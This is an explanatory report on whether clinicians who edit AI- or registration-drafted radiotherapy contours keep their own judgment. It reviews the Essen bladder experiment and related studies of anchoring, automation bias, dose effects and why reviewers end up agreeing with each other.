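# Does editing an AI draft preserve human judgment? Evidence from radiotherapy contouring

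## How a machine-drawn contour becomes an approved one

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation. About half of all people with cancer receive it at some point, according to *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026). In the most common form, a machine outside the body aims high-energy X-rays at the tumour over one to about forty sessions. Before the first session, someone must outline on a scan the tissue the beams should hit and the tissue they should spare. Clinicians call these outlines contours, and for decades they drew them by hand, slice by slice. In many hospitals, deep-learning software now produces a draft, which a clinician edits and approves.

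People in many jobs now edit machine drafts, but radiotherapy provides unusually good evidence of how they do it. A hospital can keep both the draft and the approved contour, measure the distance between them in millimetres, and calculate how the difference affects the patient's dose. Researchers can therefore check whether clinicians who start from a machine's draft still use their own judgment.

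### What a contour does to the dose

Radiation damages healthy cells as well as cancerous ones, so every treatment plan balances damage to the tumour against harm to nearby healthy tissue. *A Comprehensive Primer on Radiation Oncology for Non-Radiation Oncologists* (Beddok, Lim and colleagues, 2023) describes the target as a set of nested regions. The gross tumour volume is the tumour that a clinician can see or feel. The clinical target volume adds nearby tissue that may hold disease too small to see. The planning target volume adds a further safety margin for patient movement and equipment imprecision. Organs at risk are the healthy organs whose dose the clinician must limit.

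The clinician sets dose goals for each region. For instance, at least 95% of the target should receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose, while the parotid (a salivary gland) should receive an average of less than 20 gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation. Planning software then searches for the beams that come closest to meeting all the goals at once. It applies the goals only to tissue inside a contour, so, as Beddok and colleagues warn, it does not account for an organ that nobody has outlined.

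An error in a contour therefore becomes an error in dose. If the contour of an organ at risk is too small, the part left outside has no dose limit and may receive a high dose. If it is too large, the software protects tissue that needs no protection, sometimes by reducing the dose to an adjacent tumour, as the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) explains. A target contour that is too small leaves cancer cells underdosed, and one that is too large exposes healthy tissue to the dose meant for the tumour.

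The harm a contouring error causes depends on the organ and on where the error is. A high dose to one small spot of the spinal cord can destroy its function, whereas the lung can keep working after losing a small part, so clinicians limit how much of the lung receives a given dose. The dose falls steeply at the edge of the target, so an error of a few millimetres there can put healthy tissue into the high-dose region, while the same error on the far side of the organ may make no difference.

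Forghani, Lammers and colleagues (2026) recreated a real mistake of this kind in *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training*. During one session, staff drew part of the target outside the area in which they meant to work, and noticed only on a scan taken midway through the treatment. A person made this error, not the software, and the patient needed no change to later sessions. The researchers simulated the error on a pancreatic cancer plan with five sessions of 10 Gy each, and part of the liver received the full 10 Gy in the simulation. Three of the 41 incident reports available from the same two institutions concerned organs at risk drawn too small.

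Contouring errors also tend to repeat, because a wrong contour causes the same error in every session that uses the plan. A patient who lies slightly off position one day will probably lie differently the next, so those errors partly cancel. *Determination of institute-specific CTV-to-PTV prostate margins* classes contouring errors as systematic and as possibly the largest source of uncertainty in radiotherapy.

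### From scan to plan

The work starts with a CT scan of the patient in the treatment position, which contouring software uses to produce a draft. Older software stretched the contours of previous patients to fit the new scan. Developers of deep-learning software instead train a neural network on many scans in which people have labelled every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as part of one structure or another. The network then predicts a label for each voxel in a new scan, and the contour is the edge of the region that shares a label. Most current tools use a design called the U-Net. Its first half shrinks the image in steps, which helps the network recognise structures and where they lie. The second half rebuilds the image to full size, using direct links from the first half to recover the fine detail needed to place edges. The network learns the drawing habits of whoever labelled its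 training scans, including any that depart from the guidelines.

This method suits some structures much better than others. Organs at risk are visible, and their edges mostly follow the contrast in the image. A tumour is visible too, but its edge is often ambiguous. The clinical target volume does not appear on the scan, so clinicians infer it from the stage of the cancer, the way lymph drains from the area and any earlier surgery. TotalSegmentator, a widely known research tool that Buchner and colleagues discuss, outlines 104 anatomical structures but no target volumes. In a 2022 survey that Thompson (2025) cites in *Auto-Contouring in Residency*, about half of radiation oncologists used automatic contours for organs at risk at least half of the time, and about 3% used them for targets. Those figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but organs at risk remain the main use.

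Next, a person edits the draft. *Deep learning for autosegmentation for radiotherapy treatment planning* (Erdur, Rusche and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the current standard for clinical tools. The person's profession varies. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) uses records for 626 patients from eight departments of England's National Health Service (NHS). Dosimetrists, who work out the dose plan, did the first review of 43% of the AI-drawn sets. Clinical oncologists did 38%, and therapeutic radiographers, who deliver the treatment, did 14%. Oncologists had reviewed every set that staff drew by hand, so the software changed who checks the contours. The first reviewers judged that 15.9% of the AI sets needed no edits and that 64.4% needed only minor ones. Their rating scale had no option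 for discarding a draft and starting again.

A qualified professional must then approve the contours. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) note in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* that regulators in the United States and Europe have cleared such systems as assistants, whose contours a clinician must review and approve. NICE, England's health technology assessor, set a similar condition in 2023. The study by Guberina and colleagues concerns online adaptive radiotherapy, in which staff redraw the contours and replan at each session while the patient waits on the treatment table.

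Dosimetrists and physicists build the plan on the approved contours, and the physician checks it before treatment begins, mainly using a graph of how much of each organ receives how much dose. The graph covers only tissue inside the contours. If a draft leaves out a loop of bowel and the reviewer misses the omission, the bowel's curve won't include the dose to that loop, and the plan can look safer than it is. A physician who studies the dose laid over the scan may still notice the error, but the best chance to catch it was during the contour review.

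Use of these tools has spread quickly. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Oncology Census 2025*, to which every UK cancer centre replied, 81% of centres used AI to contour tumours or organs, and 76% of those said it had reduced their workload. A year earlier, 63% of centres used AI for any purpose, according to the College's *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. Figures from other countries are less reliable. About two thirds of the 163 German-speaking oncologists and physicists who answered *Contouring in transition* used such software routinely. In the Netherlands, 11 of 18 centres reported introducing it successfully, according to the European radiotherapy society ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026). The *ROECSG report* found that 85% of its US respondents used AI, but these 80 people were recruited through professional meetings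 and mailing lists and were probably keener on AI than most.

### Measuring the gap between two contours

To study editing, researchers need a number for how far apart two contours are. The most common is the Dice score, which measures overlap. For contours enclosing the volumes A and B,

Dice = 2 × (volume shared by A and B) ÷ (volume of A + volume of B).

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical contours. The surface Dice score compares only the boundaries. It is the share of the two surfaces that lies within a set distance, say 3 mm, of the other surface. Mean distance to agreement is the average gap between the surfaces in millimetres.

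All three are averages of a sort, and an average can hide a large local error. Imagine a cube-shaped organ with 6 cm sides and a volume of 216 cm³. Draft A falls short by about 0.4 mm on every face. Draft B is perfect except for a 2 cm cube missing from the middle of one face. Each draft encloses 208 cm³, all of it inside the organ, so each has a Dice score of 2 × 208 ÷ (216 + 208), or 0.98.

| | Draft A (slightly small all over) | Draft B (one deep notch) |
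|---|---|---|
| Dice score | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Surface Dice score, 3 mm tolerance | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Mean distance to agreement | 0.4 mm | 0.6 mm |
| Largest gap | under 1 mm | 20 mm |

Draft A needs no editing, but draft B could injure a patient. The pancreatic plans that Forghani and colleagues used allowed no more than 0.5 cm³ of bowel to receive 33 Gy or more over the whole course. If the cube were bowel, the notch would leave sixteen times that volume with no dose limit.

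The same happens with real contours. *Cone Beam Computed Tomography (CBCT)-Based Online Adaptive Radiotherapy* compared AI contours with the physicians' edited versions in four patients. For the bladder, the mean Dice score was 0.91, but the largest gap averaged 24 mm. For the bowel region, the score was 0.99, and the largest gap still averaged 7.6 mm. The largest gap can also mislead, because one stray point in a harmless place can inflate it.

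Dice scores also depend on the size of the structure. A contour that falls 1 mm short on every side scores 0.95 on the 6 cm cube and 0.68 on a 1 cm cube. That is probably part of why *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* found low scores for the optic chiasm, the small crossing of the optic nerves, although the distances were acceptable.

None of these measures accounts for where an error lies. Buchner and colleagues cite a large comparison of head and neck algorithms that found no clear correlation between geometric accuracy and whether the resulting plans met their dose limits. The reference contour in such studies is also one person's drawing or a consensus of several, and experts disagree about where some edges run.

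### Anchoring and automation bias

Two biases could keep the approved contour close to the draft. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output despite evidence or knowledge that it is wrong. The two are easy to confuse, and the Royal College of Radiologists warns clinicians about both.

Suppose a draft puts the edge of the bladder 10 mm too far out. An anchored clinician sees the error but typically corrects only part of it, perhaps moving the line 6 mm and stopping because it now looks right to her. This can happen even if she doesn't trust the software, and a colleague's rough sketch could have had the same effect. A clinician with automation bias typically leaves the line where it is because the software is usually right, even though she can see from the scan that the line is wrong or knows that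 the software often fails at this spot.

The contours alone will not always distinguish anchoring from automation bias. An unchanged line could reflect either bias, or a reviewer who never looked at that slice. A study could help separate the two biases by showing reviewers the same draft and telling half of them that a colleague drew it. In that half, automation bias should weaken but anchoring should persist.

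### Three meanings of preserved judgment

Whether editing preserves judgment depends on how we define judgment. The strictest definition is independence, meaning that the clinician would approve the same contour whichever draft they started from. Guberina and colleagues built their experiment on this idea, giving 13 physicians versions of the same bladder targets from different algorithms. Their null hypothesis was that the corrected contours would be equally close to the reference whichever algorithm had made the draft. A fair test has to allow for ordinary variation, because a clinician who draws the same organ twice will not draw exactly the same line. Dependence on the draft may also do no harm, since it improves the contour when the draft is better than what the clinician would have drawn unaided.

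A hospital may care more about safety than independence, and require only that the reviewer catch the errors that matter. Researchers can test this by placing known mistakes in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find, or by calculating the dose that results from the errors they miss. These tests can give a different result from a test of independence. If seeing the draft pulls a reviewer's contour 2 mm towards it all the way round, the contour is not independent of the draft, but the treatment plan may still meet every dose limit. Conversely, reviewers whose contours are, on average, nearly the same whichever draft they start from could still fail to notice that a draft leaves out a loop of bowel.

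Leaving a line unchanged reflects judgment only if the reviewer saw a deviation and had a reason to leave it, for instance that it lay far from the beams. The approved contour cannot show this, since the line can be the same whether the reviewer looked carefully or not at all. Asking reviewers to record what they left and why would help, though people can supply reasons afterwards. A stronger test is to place the same deviation beside the target in one case and well away from it in another. A reviewer who is deciding deliberately will correct the first and may leave the second, while one who approves drafts without checking them will treat both alike.

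## How much of a draft's error survives editing

Guberina and colleagues ran their bladder experiment at University Hospital Essen in Germany. To test whether bad drafts led to worse approved contours, they compared each physician's edited versions with a reference that wasn't based on any of the drafts.

The concern is older than deep-learning contours. Aselmaa, van Herk and colleagues raised it about a much simpler tool in *The influence of automation on tumor contouring* (2017). They recorded five physicians in Toulouse as they outlined brain tumours in three patients. On most slices, a physician could draw the first line by hand or let the software interpolate one from the lines on the slices above and below.

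The physicians corrected 48% of the interpolated lines and 47% of the hand-drawn ones, which suggests similar scrutiny. But they went back to every line they had drawn by hand, and never returned to 20 of the 136 interpolated lines after looking at them for an average of 0.6 seconds. One physician accounted for 13 of those 20, so the habit may have been largely that physician's own.

Aselmaa and colleagues warned that a physician could accept a line that missed tumour or included healthy tissue. They still recommended the tool, because it cut the average time per slice from 19 to 12 seconds and the physicians' lines agreed slightly more. They had no reference contour, so they could not tell whether the unchecked lines were wrong. The physicians also chose which slices to interpolate, and may have chosen the easier ones.

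### The Essen experiment

Because the bladder fills while the patient lies on the treatment table, staff at Essen take one scan at the start of an adaptive session, for contouring and planning, and another just before treatment to see what has moved. In the pairs of scans that Guberina and colleagues used, the first showed a clinical target volume that an oncologist had already approved, and the second showed a draft of the same target. The physician had to correct the draft until it matched the anatomy on the first scan. This meant following the same tissue from one scan to the next, without having to decide again where unseen disease might lie.

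All the drafts came from image registration, in which software aligns one scan with another and carries the contour across. One method stretched the contour to follow the changing shapes of the bladder and rectum, which AI software had outlined. A second used the brightness of the image as well as those two organs. The third copied the contour without changing its shape.

The two stretching methods nearly agreed over most of the target's surface, so comparing them there would have revealed little. The researchers searched 213 treatment sessions for patches where the first method placed the surface at least 5 mm inside the second method's. Each patch had to cover 1 to 25 cm² and lie close to a landmark, such as the edge of the pubic bone or a calcification in the prostate. This left 13 patches from ten sessions.

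To make the reference, the researchers aligned the two scans at the landmark alone and copied the nearby part of the approved contour from the first scan to the second. This works only close to the landmark, so the reference covers a patch of the target rather than the whole.

Thirteen physicians then edited the drafts in three sittings within three months, with ten cases and up to 100 minutes per sitting. Each physician edited all three drafts of every case, in random order, without knowing which method had produced a draft or whose scan it was. Every physician therefore saw the same patch under each draft, so neither differences in skill between physicians nor the difficulty of a patch can explain a difference between drafts.

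### Worse drafts stayed worse

For each physician and patch, the researchers compared the edited versions of the two stretched drafts, which gave 169 pairs. If editing had removed the draft's influence, the version edited from the worse draft would have been further from the reference in about half the pairs. It was further in 151 (89%), while the alternative hypothesis required only 65%. The proportion was 91% when the two drafts were more than about 7 mm apart and 88% when they were closer.

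The physicians made the larger edit to the worse draft in 119 of the 169 pairs (70%), but their editing did not close the gap between the drafts. To see why, we need to know how much of each draft's error they removed.

Guberina and colleagues estimated this with a regression, which fits a straight line through the errors before and after editing. They measured each error as the mean distance between the patch and its reference, and gave it a sign to show whether the draft lay too far in or too far out. The fitted line had no significant intercept, meaning that the physicians did not add a constant inward or outward shift of their own. It therefore reduces to

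average error after editing = residual share × error in the draft.

The residual share is the slope of the line. A slope of 0 means the edited contour matches the reference on average, wherever the draft began, and a slope of 1 means all of the draft's error remains after editing. The average slope was 0.70, and individual physicians' slopes ranged from 0.43 to 1.03.

Suppose a draft puts one part of the target's edge 10 mm too far in. The slopes predict the following results.

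| Who edits the draft | Residual share | Error left from 10 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Physician with the lowest share | 0.43 | 4.3 mm |
| Average physician | 0.70 | 7.0 mm |
| Physician with the highest share | 1.03 | 10.3 mm |
| Consensus of all 13 physicians | 0.62 | 6.2 mm |

The highest value differs from 1 by no more than its margin of error, so it is not evidence that this physician made drafts worse. The physician may still have edited them, because edits in the right direction in some places and the wrong direction in others can average out to no correction.

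If the average physician also edited a second draft of the same patch that was only 3 mm off, she would reduce the 10 mm error by 3 mm and the 3 mm error by 0.9 mm. The worse draft would get the larger edit but still be 7 mm off, compared with 2.1 mm for the other. Real edits scattered around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 2 mm. With that much random scatter, she would make the larger edit to the worse draft about 73% of the time, and it would still be the worse of the two after editing about 96% of the time. The observed figures were 70% and 89%, so correcting about a third of any error comes close to explaining both.

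The abstract gives the share of error corrected as 16% to 50%, but the slopes in the full text imply a range from roughly zero to 57%. Guberina and colleagues do not reconcile the two.

More experienced physicians corrected more of the draft's error, but the improvement levelled off after the first few years. Compared with physicians who had less than two years of contouring experience, the residual share was 0.13 lower for those with two to four years and 0.12 lower for those with more than four. On a 10 mm error, either difference is a little over 1 mm of extra correction.

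The researchers also merged all the physicians' edited versions of each draft with STAPLE, a statistical method that estimates the most likely true contour from several people's attempts, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. The consensus had a residual share of 0.62, which was not significantly different from the individual average. Pooling contours cancels errors in different directions, but here the draft had biased most of the physicians in the same direction. Agreement between reviewers who edit the same draft is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

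### Could something else explain the result?

The reference itself may be inaccurate. In *Interobserver variability of corresponding anatomical landmark placement* (Andreadis, Groot and colleagues, 2026), 13 observers tried to find the same landmarks on two pelvic CT scans of one patient, taken with a full and an empty bladder. Their placements typically fell 1.4 mm from the group's central point on bone and 3.0 mm on soft tissue, and varied more where the anatomy had deformed more. If the Essen landmarks were similarly uncertain, some references could be a few millimetres off.

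An error of that size might change which of two similar drafts is judged worse. It could not easily produce the whole effect, because the reference is off by the same amount for every draft of that patch. That would not make the edited contours follow the drafts.

The rest of the target's surface provides a check that needs no reference. There the two stretched drafts lay a median of 1.8 mm apart, and about 75% of that gap remained after the same physician had edited both. The final contour therefore depended on the draft well beyond the 13 chosen patches, though this comparison cannot show which version was right.

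The reference also avoids a problem that *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes in diagnostic imaging. If the reference has the same errors as the AI, readers are scored as correct for accepting an AI mistake and penalized for spotting it. At Essen, an oncologist had produced the approved contour on the first scan by correcting a software draft, so it may not have marked the diseased tissue perfectly. But the physicians' task was to reproduce that contour on the second scan, including any flaws.

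The sample is a more serious weakness. The researchers calculated the 95% confidence interval for their main result, 84% to 94%, as if the 169 pairs were independent, but the pairs come from only 13 patches, each edited by all 13 physicians. A different set of patches could give a noticeably different figure, which the interval does not allow for. The same method produced the worse draft in 11 of the 13 patches, so the comparison is largely between one method's failures and another's successes. The physicians all worked at one hospital and may have learned to edit in the same way.

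The researchers also chose the patches because the drafts disagreed there by more than 5 mm. The figure of 151 out of 169 therefore applies to large local errors and doesn't measure how often they occur. In *Online adaptive radiotherapy for bladder cancer using a simultaneous integrated boost*, a study of patients treated on the same type of machine, physicians changed the draft of the visible tumour in 67% of sessions. When they did, the largest gap between the two versions was typically 9 mm, and 96% of the corrections made the contour bigger. Large errors are evidently not rare in this kind of treatment, and they tend to be in the same direction as most of those at Essen.

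The Essen paper's title refers to "AI-based contouring algorithms", which is only partly accurate. AI drew the bladder and rectum contours that guided two of the methods, but the targets came from registration, and the rigid copy involved no AI. Physicians may behave the same way when a neural network draws the targets directly, but the experiment did not test this.

Registration is also improving. In *Personalising Deformable Image Registration with Clinical Context and Deformation History* (2026), two oncology reviewers each rated target contours for 20 cases without knowing which method had produced them. They judged that 82.5% of the new method's contours needed at most minor edits, compared with 45% for an existing method. If physicians keep leaving 70% of a draft's error, a better draft will still lead to a better final contour, and a hospital can't rely on the reviewer to make up for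 a poor choice of software.

### What the experiment cannot say about unaided work

The Essen experiment shows that a bad draft leads to a worse contour than a good draft does. It doesn't show whether either leads to a worse contour than no draft, because every physician had a draft when drawing the target on the second scan.

Other studies have made that comparison, with results more favourable to drafts. *Clinical validation of deep learning algorithms for radiotherapy targeting* reports a test in which eight experts outlined lung tumours either from scratch or by editing a draft without being told its source. The median Dice score against the contours used in treatment was 0.70 from scratch and 0.69 with an AI draft, and the surface Dice score was 0.43 from scratch and 0.38 with an AI draft. Neither difference was statistically significant. Starting from an AI draft cut the median time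 from 15.5 minutes to 5.4. The blinding was imperfect, because the experts correctly identified 73% of the AI drafts as machine-made.

Deeley, Chen and colleagues (2013) found something similar for healthy structures near brain tumours. Eight experts edited automatic contours, their own earlier contours and those of their peers, and accuracy held steady or improved with all three starting points. In areas where the experts had done badly from scratch, starting from an automatic draft cut the proportion of slices on which they missed the structure entirely from about 16% to 8%. The researchers had no physical landmark to measure against and estimated the true contours statistically, so shared errors are more likely to go undetected than with the Essen method.

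These results are compatible with the Essen ones. A draft can be better than unaided work over most of an organ and still, where it fails, leave an error that the clinician would not have made alone. An average over whole structures will mostly reflect the improvement, while the Essen researchers looked for the errors. The evidence still lacks an experiment in which physicians contour the same difficult patches with a good draft, a bad draft and no draft.

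### Whether partial correction is a bias

Guberina and colleagues attribute their result to automation bias. Anchoring explains it at least as well, because the physicians usually moved the worse draft further, but not far enough. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, since no physician edited a draft presented as a colleague's.

Some of the pull toward the draft may be justified rather than a bias. A physician's own reading of a blurry scan might typically be 3 mm off, while the software's drafts are typically 2 mm off. If the two errors are unrelated, she will be most accurate on average if she weights each source by the inverse of its squared error. The draft then gets 9/13 of the weight, or 69%, almost exactly the residual share at Essen. She would be right to rely on the draft over most of the surface.

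The same rule fails where the draft is 10 mm off, because it leaves 6.9 mm of the error in place. A disagreement that large is far outside the draft's usual range, so she should trust the draft less at that spot. The Essen physicians do not seem to have done this. They kept about 70% of the large errors in the chosen patches and about 75% of the small gaps elsewhere. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the first should have been much lower if the physicians had trusted the drafts less where they were obviously wrong.

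### What the leftover error does to the dose

The margin in the planning target volume can absorb some of the leftover error. If the contour is 4 mm short and the margin is 7 mm, the missed tissue may still receive nearly the full dose.

Guberina and colleagues looked at the tissue that lay inside the reference but outside the contour, and calculated its equivalent uniform dose. This is the even dose that would have the same effect on the tumour as the uneven dose it actually receives. Pöttgen, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Fractionation versus Adaptation for Compensation of Target Volume Changes*, give the formula for a volume of N voxels, where Dᵢ is the dose to voxel i:

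EUD = ((D₁ᵃ + D₂ᵃ + … + D_Nᵃ) ÷ N)^(1/a).

For tumours, the Essen group sets a to −20, which gives great weight to the regions that receive the least dose, because a tumour can grow back from a small region that survives. If 99% of a volume receives the full dose and 1% receives half of it, the average is 99.5% of the full dose, but the equivalent uniform dose is 63%.

With a 3 mm margin and no editing, the missed tissue received less than 95% of the prescribed dose in 5 of the 13 patches (38%). These figures are for the method that usually produced the worse draft.

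| Margin | Patches with missed tissue below 95% of the prescribed dose |
|---|---|
| 3 mm | 23% (3 of 13) |
| 5 mm | 15% (2 of 13) |
| 7 mm | 8% (1 of 13) |

Editing helped, but at a 3 mm margin it corrected the underdosing in only two of the five patches. The edited figures also come from the consensus of all 13 physicians. In a real session one physician edits alone, so the quality of the result will depend on who is on duty.

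The missed tissue was small (median 1.4% of the target), and these are doses for one session. Errors that shift between sessions partly cancel. Pöttgen and colleagues studied nine patients from the same registry whose bladders had changed shape while staff were preparing the plan. In the worst tenth of sessions, the equivalent uniform dose to the target was about 63% of the prescription or lower. Over the whole course, it stayed above 95% for every patient, and above 92.5% even when the researchers assumed that the cold spots fell in the same place every time.

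Those patients had margins of 5 to 10 mm, and the cold spots came from movement rather than editing. Leftover draft errors may do more harm. If the software tends to make the target too small on the side where the bladder expands, it will probably do so again the next day, and a physician who corrects a third of the error each time will leave the target too small in the same place.

This limits the main benefit of adaptive treatment, which is that it allows smaller margins and so spares more healthy tissue. Guberina and colleagues calculate that, if their patches are typical of the whole target, the part of the margin that allows for day-to-day changes in anatomy could shrink only to about 70% of its usual size. A hospital that now allows 10 mm for those changes would still need about 7 mm.

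## Why clinicians who edit the same draft agree more

Two clinicians who outline the same organ by hand can differ by more than a centimetre in places, so a patient's treatment depends partly on who draws the contours. Hospitals therefore count it as a benefit that software usually makes contours more alike. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies in which clinicians edited automatic contours. In nearly all of them, edited contours agreed with each other more than hand-drawn ones did. In one study, the Dice score between two oncologists' contours of the rectum rose from 0.81 to 0.96. Agreement improved most consistently for organs with clear edges, such as the lungs, bladder and heart, and improved little for lymph node regions in the pelvis and breast.

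Agreement is easy to measure because it needs no reference contour, but without one it can't show whether any of the contours is correct. Darby and colleagues warn that greater consistency does not guarantee greater accuracy. Only one of the 25 studies they reviewed explicitly assessed automation bias.

### Better contours or a shared pull

Two clinicians who edit the same draft outline of a bladder may agree more for either of two reasons. If the draft is accurate, it may help both of them put the edge in the right place, and two contours that are close to the true edge must also be close to each other. If the draft is wrong, each clinician may correct only part of the error, so their contours agree because both stayed too close to the draft and ended up on the same side of the true edge.

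In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, three people marked lesions on 16 images of the retina by correcting an AI draft, and they agreed much more than people who had marked lesions by hand. About 90% of the lesions in the corrected versions came straight from the draft. The researchers concluded that agreement rose because the draft was good and needed few corrections. But people strongly pulled towards the draft would also make few corrections, so the two explanations are easy to confuse. Some personal habits still showed in the corrected versions. One person added 20 haemorrhages, roughly doubling the number in the draft, while the other two added one between them.

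To tell whether clinicians agree more because their contours have improved or because they edited the same draft, researchers need unaided contours of the same patients and a reference contour that does not derive from the draft. Editing has improved the contours if it brings them closer to the reference as well as to each other. If it only brings them closer to each other, the agreement comes from the shared draft. This comparison is less reliable if clinicians remember their unaided contours while editing. That may have happened in five of the studies that Darby and colleagues reviewed, in which clinicians edited the draft between a week and a month after contouring the same scan by hand.

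### How two reviewers can agree and both be wrong

A little algebra shows why agreement says so little about accuracy. If we add a term for personal noise to the earlier formula for the residual share, a reviewer's error at one point on an organ's edge is

error after editing = (residual share × draft error) + personal noise.

The personal noise is whatever differs from one reviewer to the next. Two reviewers who edit the same draft, and correct the same share of its error, have the same first term. If we subtract one reviewer's error from the other's, that term cancels:

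gap between reviewers = noise of reviewer 1 − noise of reviewer 2.

The draft error has disappeared, so two reviewers will agree equally well whether the draft is 1 mm off or 10 mm off.

With a draft error of 10 mm, a residual share of 0.7 and noise with a standard deviation of 2 mm, each reviewer's contour is still 7 mm off on average, as in the earlier example. These inputs are close to the values that Guberina and colleagues found at Essen. The gap between the two reviewers' contours has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 mm. If the noise is normally distributed, the contours are within 3 mm of each other about 71% of the time. Both contours are more than 5 mm from the true edge, in the same direction, also about 71% of the time.

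Adding reviewers would not help much, as the Essen consensus showed. Averaging 13 contours would reduce the noise from 2 mm to about 0.6 mm, but the average would still be 7 mm off.

Suppose the same reviewers, working unaided, would make errors with a standard deviation of 4 mm and no common direction. The table compares their unaided contours with their edits of a good draft and a bad one. All figures are root mean squares, averages that give extra weight to large values.

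| | Unaided | Editing a draft 3 mm off | Editing a draft 10 mm off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two reviewers | 5.7 mm | 2.8 mm | 2.8 mm |
| Each reviewer's error | 4.0 mm | 2.9 mm | 7.3 mm |

Both drafts halve the gap between the reviewers, but the good draft makes them more accurate while the bad one nearly doubles their error. With these numbers, editing is more accurate than unaided work if the draft is off by less than about 5 mm. The reviewers behave exactly the same way with both drafts, so a shared pull toward the draft can itself produce better contours if the draft is good enough.

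The table also suggests a test for shared mistakes. When two people's errors are unrelated, the gap between them is typically about 1.4 (√2) times the error of either one. If the gap is much smaller than their errors, they are probably making the same mistake.

Clinicians working without AI also share some errors, because they learned from the same guidelines and look at the same blurry scan. A good AI can make their errors less similar. In the cancer-diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people without AI were right 67.8% of the time, and a majority vote raised this to 70.5%. The vote would have reached 75.6% if their mistakes had been unrelated. With AI help during the task, individuals were right 75.5% of the time and the vote 82.6%, close to the 84.9% expected if mistakes were unrelated. So using the same tool does not always lead people to make the same errors, and the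 effect has to be measured for each tool and task.

### A draft better than most readers

*Automated segmentation of brain metastases with deep learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides a clear case of better contours. Ten radiologists outlined 203 brain metastases, tumours that had spread from elsewhere in the body, in 50 patients. Each radiologist outlined every tumour twice, once by hand and once from an AI draft, in random order and at least six weeks apart. Two other experts drew the reference contours by hand.

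The median Dice score against the reference was 0.87 for unaided contours and 0.92 for edited ones. The five less experienced radiologists improved more than their senior colleagues (0.05 compared with 0.03), and both groups scored 0.92 when they edited the draft.

The draft alone scored 0.91, so the radiologists' edits added only about 0.01. Most of the gain came from starting closer to the reference. Luo and colleagues also report that the software did worse on irregular tumours and was unreliable on those touching the membranes around the brain. A median over all the tumours cannot show how well the radiologists corrected the drafts for these harder cases.

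### A draft worse than the clinicians

The one study in the review that explicitly assessed automation bias found the opposite result for its treatment target. In *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists at a hospital in Birjand, Iran, each with more than ten years of experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs of 15 patients by hand. Two months later, they edited outlines that a commercial program called Limbus had drafted from the same scans.

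They did each task twice, at least two weeks apart. The researchers told them the scans came from 30 different patients, to make them less likely to recognise a repeated scan. A panel of one radiologist and two prostate oncologists then drew the reference contours together. The researchers added ten more patients for the comparison with the reference.

The figures below are mean Dice scores. The first column compares the two oncologists with each other, and the other columns compare contours with the reference.

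| Structure | Agreement between oncologists, unaided → edited | Raw draft against reference | First oncologist against reference, unaided → edited | Second oncologist against reference, unaided → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate target | 0.78 → 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.83 → 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.76 → 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.91 → 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.91 → 0.94 |
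| Right femoral head | 0.88 → 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.95 |
| Left femoral head | 0.87 → 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.93 |

Agreement rose for every structure, but on the prostate target both oncologists were less accurate when they edited a draft than when they worked unaided. Their edits closed about two thirds of the gap between the draft's accuracy and the accuracy they had reached by hand. On the rectum, the first oncologist's Dice score fell. The second oncologist's stayed the same, although that oncologist's largest deviations from the reference grew. Accuracy did not fall significantly on the bladder or the femoral heads (the balls of the hip joints).

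The 1.4 rule gives a rough check on whether the oncologists' errors were independent. It can be applied to the amount by which a Dice score falls short of 1, because this shortfall grows roughly in line with the average distance between two contours. On the prostate target, the unaided oncologists had shortfalls of 0.15 and 0.17 against the reference. If their errors were unrelated, the shortfall between their two contours should be about √(0.15² + 0.17²), or 0.23, and it was 0.22. After editing, their shortfalls against the reference were 0.19 and 0.20. Unrelated errors would then give a shortfall of about 0.28 between the two contours, but it was 0.11. This suggests that the oncologists' errors were almost independent when they worked unaided and largely shared when they edited the draft.

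The edited bladder contours show the same pattern, with a predicted shortfall of about 0.08 and an actual one of 0.01. The oncologists apparently followed the draft there too, but it was as good as their own work, so following it didn't reduce their accuracy. The draft was clearly worse than their own contours only on the prostate target and the rectum, and they lost accuracy on those same two structures.

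The study is small, and the losses of 0.03 and 0.04 on the prostate target only just reached statistical significance. The oncologists always worked by hand first, so the order could have affected the results. Arjmandi and colleagues do not say whether the two oncologists on the reference panel were the same two who took part in the study. If they were, the reference may reflect their drawing habits, which would favour their unaided contours.

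### What the dose results add

For nine patients, the researchers also calculated how the contours affected the dose. In one test, they made a plan for the reference contours with a prescribed dose of 70 Gy. They then kept the beams unchanged and measured the dose to each oncologist's version of the planning target volume. The table shows the dose that at least 95% of that volume received.

| Contours | First oncologist | Second oncologist |
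|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70 Gy | 70 Gy |
| Unaided | 46 Gy | 57 Gy |
| Edited | 59 Gy | 67 Gy |

By this measure, the edited contours look better than the unaided ones, even though they were less accurate. The edited contours were too small in the middle of the prostate, while the unaided ones tended to be too large there. A contour that is too small fits more easily inside the high-dose region, so it scores well even though it leaves out part of the prostate.

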